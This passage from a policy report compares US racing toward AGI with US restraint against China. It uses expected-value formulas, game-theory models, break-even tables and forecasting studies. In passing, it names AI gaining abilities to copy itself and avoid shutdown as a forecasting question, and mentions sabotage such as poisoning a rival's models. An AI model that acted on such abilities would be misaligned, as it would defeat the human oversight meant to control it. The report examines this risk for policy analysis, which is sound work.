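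In Roussel and colleagues' model, if the leader pauses and the follower races, a catastrophe can happen only when the follower wins, so the risk falls from 15 per cent to about 6. In the base case, unilateral restraint does not lower the risk at all. The true effect is probably between the two, because the United States could finish first with a carefully built system and still face a badly built Chinese one a few months later. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that the race in their model stops when somebody wins, and that a loser who kept going could change the result.

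### Whether an agreement would last

Aarne and Petrie start from a later point, when two states already have an agreement and each is deciding whether to break it in secret. Keeping the agreement is worth 1. U(W) is the value of winning a race, P(doom) is the chance that an uncontrolled race ends in catastrophe, and P(W|D) is the chance that the state that cheats first goes on to win. Defeat and catastrophe are both worth 0. The agreement holds if

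U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W|D) < 1.

If winning is worth 1.5 and the risk of catastrophe is 10 per cent, multiplying 1.5 by the 90 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe gives 1.35. A state then gains by cheating only if its chance of winning is above 74 per cent. If winning is worth 2, the product is 1.8 and the threshold falls to 56 per cent.

The bell curve used earlier for the American lead can roughly convert these percentages into time. If two countries start level, a secret head start of about four months gives the cheater a 74 per cent chance of winning, and a head start of less than a month gives it a 56 per cent chance. Inspectors who took three months to discover a hidden training run would be fast enough in the first case but far too slow in the second.

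The weak point is the score for defeat, which Aarne and Petrie themselves call unrealistic. Raising it can make cheating much more tempting, though they expect only a modest effect. If defeat is worth 0.5 and winning 1.5, the highest chance of victory at which the agreement still holds falls from 74 to 61 per cent. If defeat is still worth 0.5 but winning is worth 2, it falls from 56 to 41 per cent, so the agreement would collapse even if inspectors caught every cheat at once and neither side got a head start. Their conclusion that agreements could be stable under reasonable assumptions therefore depends a good deal on treating defeat as being as bad as the end of the world.

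An error in their analysis makes agreements look harder to sustain. They write that cooperation is stable, whatever the cheater's chance of winning, once P(doom) exceeds 1 ÷ U(W), where U(W) is the value of winning. Their own inequality gives a threshold of 1 − 1 ÷ U(W). If winning is worth 1.5, the correct threshold is 33 per cent, not 67 per cent.

In this model, China would be eager to sign the agreement and the United States would hesitate. The base case gives racing a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe and a 90 per cent chance of an American lead. If winning is again worth 1.5, racing is worth 1.5 × 0.8 × 0.9, or 1.08, to the United States, slightly more than the agreement. It is worth only 0.12 to China. In Roussel and colleagues' model, by contrast, the leader is willing to sign and the follower is not.

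The models differ on what happens after both sides stop. In Aarne and Petrie's model, the agreement preserves the balance of power, so nobody ever dominates, whereas in Roussel and colleagues' model the competition continues after the pause and the leader usually wins. Beijing would have good reason to prefer a lasting settlement to a pause that kept it eight months behind until the race resumed. The base case's version of mutual restraint is closer to the pause, since the United States still leads 85 per cent of the time. Anyone who proposes that version should probably expect to offer China something more.

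### Sabotage in place of agreement

Both countries might also try to slow each other down. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the contest as a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation would bring the most economic growth but both countries end up sabotaging each other. Adding powerful new weapons, repeated rounds or pre-emptive strikes to the model makes the competition worse, whereas Abraham and colleagues hope that repeated rounds would ease it. Root finds conditions for cooperation only after adding dangers that accumulate over time, such as misuse, misalignment and the spread of the technology.

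Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) think the threat of sabotage could keep the peace. Under what they call *mutual assured AI malfunction*, no state makes a bid for dominance because it knows that rivals would sabotage the attempt, so both sides would hold back without a treaty. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes escalating forms of sabotage, from cyberattacks and the poisoning of models to the destruction of data centres, and notes that the arrangement is stable only if each side can see what the other is doing and can stop it.

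*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, by a RAND researcher, argues that the threat of sabotage isn't credible because neither country could carry it out without nuclear weapons. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that deterrence works only if both governments already believe in it, and that better algorithms and chips would eventually let a country do without the large data centres that its rival could attack. They still think deterrence might buy time. But if cyberattacks stopped working, the countries would have to threaten missile strikes instead, and a mistaken belief about what was happening inside one building could start a war. A government that counts on sabotage to restrain China should therefore assume a higher chance of war than the 10 per cent in the base case.

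### What China seems to want

The best evidence that China might reciprocate is that it doesn't seem to be racing to superintelligence now. Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, find that China's public statements and behavior don't clearly suggest it wants to get there first. They see none of the secrecy and tight control of technology that marked the nuclear arms race. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies the politics of AI, as concluding that people associated with the United States constructed almost all of the story that China is racing for lasting dominance. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum made a similar case in 2025, pointing out that governments were investing relatively little in frontier systems, researchers still moved between leading laboratories and countries, and companies were publishing many of their best models. Kyle Chan likewise testified to Congress that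 Chinese policymakers care more about using AI throughout the economy than about AGI.

Other evidence suggests that China might not hold back. Roussel and colleagues report that the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think-tank that opposes a ban, cites Alibaba's plan to reach superintelligence. Alibaba's head, Eddie Wu, announced the plan with more than $53 billion of investment. One company's plan is not government policy, but the Chinese government has not stopped it. The government could also run a secret programme, so its public behaviour is limited evidence of what it would do. And the openness that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe may have had a commercial motive. A Chinese company that is behind can win users by giving its models away, and might stop once it was ahead.

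China may be unwilling to stop even if it isn't racing. A country can want AI mainly for its factories and still refuse a limit that would leave it dependent on a rival. The article by the minister of state security, who complained that hostile forces were using AI against the political system, could suggest either that China would accept limits or that it would refuse them. A party that fears losing control has reason to avoid AI that nobody controls, but also to want AI at least as strong as its enemies'.

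Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel compelled to race if the American story becomes widely believed. They also note that the United States hasn't raced consistently, since it loosened its chip export controls several times and allowed conditional sales of Nvidia's H200. The Commerce Department has tightened the controls again since they wrote. If they are right about how Beijing forms its views, evidence from before the autumn of 2026 may make China look more willing to hold back than it is now.

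China's early behaviour under an agreement would also be hard to interpret. If both countries promised to build nothing more capable than today's best American model, China could keep the promise for about eight months without slowing down, and the American lead would be gone by the time the limit began to constrain it. A limit on each country's computing power for training would affect both from the first day, so China would have to give something up to comply, and Washington would learn more from China's compliance.

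If Chinese laboratories slowed down only because they had less American work to copy, that would raise *q*, the chance of an American lead, but the world would not get the extra safety work that mutual restraint is supposed to bring.

### Checking that the other side has stopped

In Abraham and colleagues' model, each country always wants to accelerate if it believes its rival will. An agreement therefore depends on each side being able to show that it is complying. Rendall and colleagues ask whether anyone could verify a worldwide halt and whether states would accept the necessary monitoring. Building a frontier model still takes large data centres, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider relatively easy to monitor. But inspectors might learn military or commercial secrets while looking for violations. More efficient algorithms will also gradually let developers do the same work with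 less hardware, so verification could work well for some years and then fail.

In 2026 the US and Chinese governments made little visible progress towards verifying each other's restraint. The dialogue and incident channel they announced in September let them talk and warn each other, but not inspect each other's data centres. More than 1,300 computer scientists have signed an open letter urging Washington to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing frontier AI, which suggests that the tools are not ready.

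In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) cite the letter and ask when rival firms would slow to a safe pace without a government making them. They model two firms that choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a steady rate. Once the more capable firm advances beyond what is safe, both face a continuing risk of a disaster that would end their profits. If the risk is low, racing is the only equilibrium in their main analysis. If it is high, the firms keep to the safe pace, and in between they may do either.

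Suppose that two racing firms would see their profits grow by 20 per cent a year, and safety research moves at 60 per cent of the firms' top speed. If both firms slowed to the speed of safety research, their profits would grow by 12 per cent a year, which is 8 percentage points less. They would be jointly better off slowing down if racing carried a constant risk of disaster above 8 per cent a year. Faster safety research therefore favours restraint, because the firms would give up less growth by keeping to its speed.

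In Fudenberg and Koh's main model, each firm can see the other's progress. Pacing becomes harder to sustain if a firm can keep a new AI model secret for a while, as American companies already do, because the firm can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China, although a government wants more than profit. If they do, an agreement that covered only released models would leave out unreleased models, which each side most needs to see.

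Aarne and Petrie compare two ways of policing an agreement. In one, inspectors could detect violations but not prevent them. Each country would keep a large stock of unrestricted chips, and if the agreement broke down, both could turn all of them to dangerous work at once. In the other, the chips could block forbidden work. That would prevent ordinary cheating, but a country that found a way around the controls would gain a bigger advantage, because its rival's chips would still be restricted. In either system, discovering one secret data centre would make people suspect there were more. The cheater could try to restore trust by accepting more intrusive inspections for a time.

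The United States needs less trust in China if it can detect cheating quickly. The break-even chance of 58 per cent assumes that the United States keeps holding back even if China races. Suppose instead that it finds out after three months that China has not slowed down, and resumes racing. Under the bell curve used earlier, its chance of leading falls from 90 to 79 per cent. If everything else returns to the values for racing, its score is 0.729, and the initial chance that China will reciprocate needs to be only about 31 per cent. If it finds out after one month, that chance needs to be only about 11 per cent. These figures assume that China either cheats from the start or never does, so inspections would have to continue after the trial.

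A defensible estimate of the chance that China would match a long American slowdown made without an agreement is 10 to 45 per cent, though this range is a judgement. The lower end reflects China's incentive, as the follower, to overtake the United States, and the upper end reflects the evidence that China is not yet racing. Even a 45 per cent chance is too low to justify a long unilateral slowdown in the base case, but most of the range is high enough to justify a one-month trial with good detection.

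The United States could also race until an agreement with inspections took effect. Its score would then be 0.764 plus 0.079 times the chance of reaching an agreement, which is never lower than the score for racing alone. A government that can make this conditional offer has an easier choice than one that must either race or slow down alone. But racing in the meantime may convince Beijing that Washington will never stop. Suppose the chance of an agreement is 30 per cent if the United States races while it negotiates. Holding back for three months first would then score higher only if it raised that chance above about 51 per cent.

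## Which changes in the inputs reverse the verdict

Racing beats restraint in the base case by 0.764 to 0.745. Raising the misalignment risk under racing by two percentage points reverses that result, but raising the war risk by 70 points does not.

### One input at a time

Racing's score is 0.955 × (1 − m), where m is racing's misalignment risk and 0.955 is the product of the factors for war and for who leads. Restraint scores 0.745, so the two are equal when m is 22 per cent. The table gives the break-even value of each input, with the others held at their base-case values.

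| Input | Base case | Break-even value |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment risk under racing | 20% | 22% |
| Misalignment risk under restraint | 15% | 12.9% |
| Value gap | 0.4 | 0.29 |
| Chance that the United States leads under restraint | 70% | 75.5% |
| Chance that the United States leads under racing | 90% | 84% |
| Chance of war under racing | 15% | 86% |
| Chance of war under restraint | 10% | None |
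| Chance that a war turns nuclear | 10% | None |
| Loss from a conventional war | 1% | 52% |
| Loss from a nuclear war | 25% | None up to 100% |

Even if restraint made a war over Taiwan impossible, its score would rise only to 0.748. If every such war turned nuclear, racing would still win, by 0.739 to 0.729. The base case sets the loss from a nuclear war at a quarter of the loss from a misalignment catastrophe, which some readers will think far too low. If the two were equally bad (Ln = 1), restraint would win once at least 49 per cent of wars turned nuclear, which is about twice the top of the range defended earlier.

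### Two inputs together

Someone who worries about rushed development may also care less about which country wins, so the next table varies both inputs. It shows how large the value gap must be for racing to be the better choice at each of five levels of misalignment risk under racing. The risk under restraint stays at 15 per cent.

| Misalignment risk under racing | Racing wins if the value gap is above |
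|---|---|
| 15% | 0.01 |
| 20% | 0.29 |
| 25% | 0.56 |
| 30% | 0.82 |
| 35% | 1.06 |

In the first row, both policies carry the same misalignment risk, so the value gap only has to offset racing's extra risk of war. Each additional five percentage points of misalignment risk raises the gap required to justify racing by about a quarter.

The last figure looks odd, because a value gap of 1 already means that a safe Chinese-led world is as bad as losing control to AI. For someone who believes that, only a safe American-led outcome has any value. With a 35 per cent misalignment risk, racing produces that outcome 58.5 per cent of the time (0.65 × 0.90), compared with 59.5 per cent under restraint (0.85 × 0.70), so even this person should prefer restraint. Racing makes sense at this level of risk only for someone who thinks a safe Chinese-led world is *worse* than a misalignment catastrophe, because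 racing cuts the chance of that world from 25.5 to 6.5 per cent while raising the chance of catastrophe from 15 to 35 per cent.

### Three profiles

An official who trusts American laboratories, a researcher who fears losing control of AI, and a diplomat who fears war might fill in the formula like this. Where two figures appear, the first is for racing and the second is for restraint.

| | Official | Researcher | Diplomat |
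|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment risk | 6%, 5% | 40%, 15% | 5%, 5% |
| Chance that the United States leads | 90%, 60% | 90%, 70% | 90%, 70% |
| Value gap | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.05 |
| Chance of war | 10%, 10% | 15%, 10% | 40%, 10% |
| Chance that a war turns nuclear | 10% | 10% | 30% |
| **Score for racing** | **0.881** | **0.573** | **0.914** |
| **Score for restraint** | **0.720** | **0.745** | **0.928** |

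The official should race, and evidence about Taiwan should not change that, because racing would still score 0.854, higher than restraint, even if it made a war certain. For restraint to score higher, the official would have to believe that racing carried a misalignment risk of 23 per cent instead of 6.

The researcher should hold back, and evidence about China should not change that either. Even if racing guaranteed an American lead and removed all risk of war, it would score 0.60, still far below 0.745.

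The diplomat's verdict depends on how much racing raises the chance of war. If the chance were 10 per cent under both policies, racing would win by 0.937 to 0.928. For restraint to win, racing has to raise the chance to about 22 per cent, an increase of at least 12 points. The defensible range for this increase goes up only to ten points, although seven would be enough if the average loss from a war were at the top of its range.

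War matters so much to the diplomat because the two policies otherwise differ little. Both carry the same misalignment risk, and the diplomat sees a value gap of only 0.05 between one country leading and the other. Racing's 20-point better chance of leading is therefore worth just 0.05 × 0.20, or 0.01. If the value gap were above about 0.12, the diplomat should race despite the risk of war.

In the rule of thumb, the war term is the average loss from a war times the war difference. War changes the verdict only if the benefit of a better chance of leading exceeds the misalignment difference by less than this term. With both war inputs at the top of their ranges, the term is 0.15 × 0.10, or 0.015, so war can change the verdict only when the other two terms are within about one and a half points of each other.

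### The defensible ranges

The base case is only an illustration, so its exact break-even values matter less than whether they fall inside the ranges defended earlier. This table shows the effect of moving one input at a time to each end of its range.

| Input | Range | Winner at the low end | Winner at the high end |
|---|---|---|---|
| War difference | −4 to 10 points | Racing by 0.021 | Racing by 0.017 |
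| Average loss from a war | 0.003 to 0.15 | Racing by 0.020 | Racing by 0.014 |
| Misalignment difference, unilateral restraint | −2 to 9 points | Racing by 0.080 | Restraint by 0.016 |
| Value gap, everyone counted equally | 0.05 to 0.85 | Restraint by 0.042 | Racing by 0.097 |
| Value gap, American national interest | 0.3 to 1 | Racing by 0.001 | Racing by 0.123 |
| Fall in the chance of leading, three-month slowdown | 2 to 16 points | Restraint by 0.042 | Racing by 0.005 |
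| Fall in the chance of leading, twelve-month slowdown | 14 to 66 points | Restraint by 0.002 | Racing by 0.174 |

The conclusion about war survives. Racing still wins by 0.008 with the war difference and the average loss both at their highest.

The last two rows underrate long slowdowns, because they assume that a three-month slowdown and a twelve-month one both reduce misalignment risk by five points. A year of extra safety work should reduce it more than three months would. A better comparison is how much each slowdown must reduce the risk to make up for the lead it gives up. The chances of leading given below come from the bell curve used earlier, with an expected lead of eight months.

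| Unilateral slowdown | Chance that the United States leads | Misalignment risk it has to remove |
|---|---|---|
| Three months, and China loses half as much time | 85% | 1.6 points |
| Three months, and China's pace is unaffected | 79% | 3.7 points |
| Twelve months, and China loses half as much time | 63% | 10 points |
| Twelve months, and China's pace is unaffected | 26% | More than the whole 20 points |

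A three-month slowdown has to remove two to four points to be worth it. That is well inside the defensible range, but it is uncertain whether three months would be long enough. A year-long slowdown by the United States alone has to remove at least ten points, which is just above the range. This second conclusion holds only for people with a fairly large value gap. If the gap is below about 0.37, a year-long slowdown that removed nine points would be worth it, as long as Chinese laboratories also lost half a year.

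Mutual restraint with inspections does much better. If the United States is as likely to lead as it would be under racing, the value gap affects both scores equally, and restraint wins even if it removes only one percentage point of misalignment risk. If the slowdown lowers the chance of leading by five percentage points, restraint has to remove 1.6 points of misalignment risk to win, which is near the bottom of the defensible range of 1 to 15. So the case for a verified mutual slowdown hardly depends on how one feels about China, but it holds only if the two countries can achieve such a slowdown.

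Several inputs can also be wrong at once. For a three-month unilateral slowdown, the next table combines the ends of the three input ranges that matter most.

| Misalignment difference | Value gap | Chance of leading falls 2 points | Chance of leading falls 16 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 points | 0.05 | Racing by 0.019 | Racing by 0.025 |
| −2 points | 0.85 | Racing by 0.030 | Racing by 0.123 |
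| 9 points | 0.05 | Restraint by 0.090 | Restraint by 0.084 |
| 9 points | 0.85 | Restraint by 0.068 | Racing by 0.037 |

In seven of the eight combinations, the policy with the lower misalignment risk wins. Moving every war input to either end of its range doesn't change the winner in any of the eight. A short unilateral slowdown could be a clear mistake or clearly right, depending on how much it improves safety, so no verdict on it is robust.

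### Where particular writers stand

Few people in this debate have stated more than two or three of the inputs, so the formula can place them only in part.

In *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner argues for racing without giving probabilities. He thinks the odds of a good enough treaty are slim, and he writes that if America and its allies lose, "we risk it all", which suggests a value gap near 1. With a gap of 1 and the base case's other inputs, racing is the better choice until its misalignment risk reaches 34 per cent.

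He also thinks the United States may need to stop for something like six months during a very rapid advance to make sure its systems are safe. He says a lead of two years instead of two months could be decisive. The bell curve supports this, since a six-month delay would lower the chance of leading by about 0.2 percentage points if the expected lead were two years, but from 63 to 26 per cent if it were two months. With the present lead of about eight months, the chance would fall from 90 to 63 per cent. At a value gap of 1, no reduction in misalignment risk could make up for that, so on his own inputs the pause would not yet be worthwhile.

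Roussel and colleagues assume a 15 per cent risk after a race and none after a pause. With those risks, racing is the better choice in the base case only if the value gap is above 0.70. The 15 per cent comes from surveys that did not compare a race with a pause, so the zero is less well supported than the 15 per cent. If a pause left a 5 per cent risk, the threshold would fall to 0.51.

Katzke and Futerman don't estimate the risk of losing control, but in their argument a belief in decisive advantage raises both that risk and the value gap. Suppose this belief doubles someone's value gap from 0.4 to 0.8. Racing then remains the better choice until its misalignment risk reaches about 30 per cent, instead of 22. But if the same belief also raises their estimate of racing's risk from 20 to 31 per cent and leaves restraint's at 15, the verdict changes from racing to restraint, a reversal they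 would miss by changing the value gap alone.

Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, splits the case for racing into four claims that people usually accept or reject together: (1) AI could in principle give one superpower a decisive strategic advantage, (2) it would be good if the United States had that advantage, (3) the United States can get it soon enough to justify the effort, and (4) trying to get it is the United States' best option even after rivals react. The first three mostly concern the value gap, while the fourth is the verdict itself, so someone can accept the first three and still reject racing.

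He doubts the third. The United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, and he counts all three wars as failures. They show that even a large advantage may not let one country control another. He adds that modern states have never found a way they consider morally acceptable to impose their way of life on the few people of North Sentinel Island, who have Stone Age tools. The island is a weak comparison, since nobody has much to gain from conquering it. In the example used earlier to calculate the value gap, the leader had a two-in-three chance of gaining lasting dominance. Lowering that chance to about one in two reduces the gap to its break-even value of 0.29. If dominance were impossible, the gap would be zero and restraint would win by 0.847 to 0.796.

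### Which answers are worth most

Some cruxes are worth more effort to settle than others, and the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) has developed a method for finding the most informative questions. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three *superforecasters*, people with an outstanding record of prediction. They asked each person which events would greatly change their estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. They turned the answers into 75 precise questions, and eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how much it would change their own forecast of extinction.

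McCaslin and colleagues rank the questions by *value of information*, which measures how much someone can expect the answer to change their estimate. A question scores low if the event would change the estimate a lot but almost certainly won't happen. On average, the new questions about events up to 2030 were nine times as informative as popular AI questions on forecasting websites. But eight forecasters are a small sample. Even the best question, about AI causing many deaths while the authorities fail to respond effectively, scored only about 6 per cent of the maximum.

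A government needs a slightly different measure, the average gain from knowing an input's true value, because an answer can change its beliefs without changing what it should do. Suppose the value gap is either 0.05 or 0.85, with chances that average out to the base case's 0.4. A government that doesn't know which is true should race, for an average score of 0.764. If it learns that the gap is 0.05, it should hold back instead, which scores 0.042 more than racing. If it learns that the gap is 0.85, it should still race. The lower gap has a 56 per cent chance, so knowing the answer is worth about 0.024. The table repeats the calculation for other inputs, using the ends of their ranges and keeping their averages at the base case's values. For China's response, it uses the earlier scores for mutual restraint and racing, and an assumed 30 per cent chance that China would reciprocate.

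| What the government finds out | Possible answers | Gain in expected score |
|---|---|---|
| Whether China would hold back too | Yes or no | 0.024 |
| The value gap | 0.05 or 0.85 | 0.024 |
| The misalignment difference | −2 or 9 points | 0.010 |
| The war difference | −4 or 10 points | 0 |

By this measure, China's response and the value gap are the biggest cruxes, misalignment comes next, and the effect of racing on war is not a crux. The order depends on how much lead the United States would give up. The base case assumes a loss of 20 points, so how bad a Chinese lead would be is important. A three-month slowdown would give up less of the lead, so the misalignment difference becomes the biggest crux, as the eight combinations showed.

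Since no study can settle the moral part of the value gap, research funding would probably do more good if it went to studying how extra time affects safety and how Beijing would respond to an offer.

### How far argument can settle them

FRI has also tested whether people who disagree about AI can resolve their differences by talking. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)* (Jhrosenberg, AvitalM and colleagues, 2024) describes how 22 people spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and arguing about the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100. Half were sceptics, mostly superforecasters, and half were experts who were worried about AI. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent, and the worried group's fell from 25 to 20 per cent. Many participants said the discussions were not what had changed their minds.

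They also looked for questions whose answers, due by 2030, would bring the two sides closer together. One of the best was whether METR or a similar safety organisation would find that AI had gained dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. A typical pair of opponents could expect the answer to narrow the gap between them from 22.7 points to 21.5, or by about 5 per cent. This is less disappointing than it sounds because, as Jhrosenberg and colleagues point out, the two sides would already have disagreed less if a single question could have settled the matter.

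Much of the disagreement was about timing. The sceptics gave a 30 per cent chance that AI would cause one of several very bad outcomes within the next thousand years, and the worried group gave 40 per cent. But the worried group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics expected this by 2450. A disaster centuries away depends very little on whether the United States races this decade, so the sceptics can think AI is dangerous in the long run and still put the misalignment difference near zero.

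With the sceptics' estimate of 0.12 per cent, racing would be the better choice for any value gap above about 0.015, if restraint removed all of that risk and the other inputs stayed at the base case. But the study counted only extinction or an unrecoverable collapse of civilization, not futures in which people survive but have permanently lost control. Ryan Greenblatt, commenting on the study, put extinction at perhaps a fifth as likely as extremely bad outcomes from AI in general, so 0.12 per cent may be too low to use as *m*.

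One sceptic thought that a 1 per cent chance of 60 per cent of humanity dying called for the same policy as a 25 per cent chance, since both were far too high. That is reasonable for precautions that only slightly reduce the chance of leading. Safety rules that reduce it by one percentage point lower expected value by 0.004 in the base case, and they are worth having even if they only halve a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe, which raises expected value by about 0.005. The argument fails for restraint that reduces the chance of leading by 20 points, because that lowers expected value by about 0.08, more than removing a 1 per cent risk entirely would gain.

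Other attempts to settle such disagreements have had similar results. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a tournament in which specialists and superforecasters had four months and an incentive to persuade each other, but neither side moved the other much. Scientists who run joint studies with their opponents do a little better. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* found that about 34 per cent of such researchers reported that somebody had changed their beliefs, 24 per cent reported no change, and 41 per cent said it was complicated. Those researchers could run an experiment together, but people who disagree about racing have no such test. If a government waits for them to agree, AGI may arrive first.

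### Are the numbers made up?

The base case's numbers are made up, but the rest of the method is easier to defend. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* defines *deep uncertainty* as a situation where people don't know, or can't agree on, how a system works, how likely the outcomes are, or how much each outcome is worth. The choice between racing and restraint meets all three conditions. RAND criticises "predict-then-act", the habit of predicting the future and then choosing the best policy for it. It recommends testing each policy against many possible futures and looking for a policy that does reasonably well in most of them and can change as people learn more. Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, hopes this approach can also repair communication between experts, officials and the public.

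Break-even values fit that advice because people who disagree about a probability can use them to check whether their disagreement changes the verdict. They can see that the chance of war under racing is below 86 per cent without knowing the exact figure. The eight combinations above are a very small version of the testing that RAND does by computer.

Such tests still require judgement about where each input's range should end. One way to choose under deep uncertainty is to pick the policy that, in its worst case, falls least far below the better policy. Across the eight combinations, racing falls short by at most 0.090 and a three-month slowdown by at most 0.123, so this rule favours racing. But it would favour the slowdown if the top of the range for the value gap were 0.55 instead of 0.85.

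A policy that can change course is less exposed to this problem. The United States could slow down for a one-month trial, then resume racing if China had kept racing. In the base case, this risks only about 0.010 for a possible gain of 0.079.

A break-even value such as 75.5 per cent also looks more precise than anyone's knowledge of the future, because the calculation is exact but its inputs are not. An estimate of 70 per cent is too close to that value to support a confident verdict, since nobody can tell a 70 per cent chance of leading from a 76 per cent one. By contrast, an estimated five-point difference in the risk of war could be several times too high or too low without changing the result. Vague words would not avoid the difficulty, because someone who says that racing is "somewhat riskier" but "clearly worth it" is making the same comparison in a form nobody can check.

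A harder objection to answer is that an author can choose numbers to reach a conclusion decided in advance. The three profiles prove that this is possible, since they use the same formula and give different verdicts. Even a neutral-looking base case has an effect. Because it starts close to a tie, every important input seems able to reverse the verdict, whereas with the official's numbers only a very large change in the misalignment risk would. The best protection is to let someone who disagrees with the author choose the inputs. If racing still loses with figures its supporters would accept, or wins with figures its opponents would accept, the author's preferences can't be the reason. This protects only against biased inputs. A formula that omits a danger, such as a president or a company using AGI to seize power, can mislead even when both sides agree on every number in it.

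Some forecasters object that lists of cruxes give readers numbers without reasons. *The rationale shaped hole at the heart of forecasting*, a forum post, says that FRI's collaboration did better than most but that its cruxes don't help readers improve their understanding of how the world works. *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* adds that experts on new technologies disagree about causes as well as probabilities, and suggests using conditional forecasts to find out which causes they have in mind. The objection also applies to the tables in this report. Two people can both put the misalignment difference at five points, one because she expects tired engineers to skip tests and the other because he expects American restraint to make Chinese laboratories more careful. They would reach the same verdict today, but a report that China had sped up would change only his verdict.
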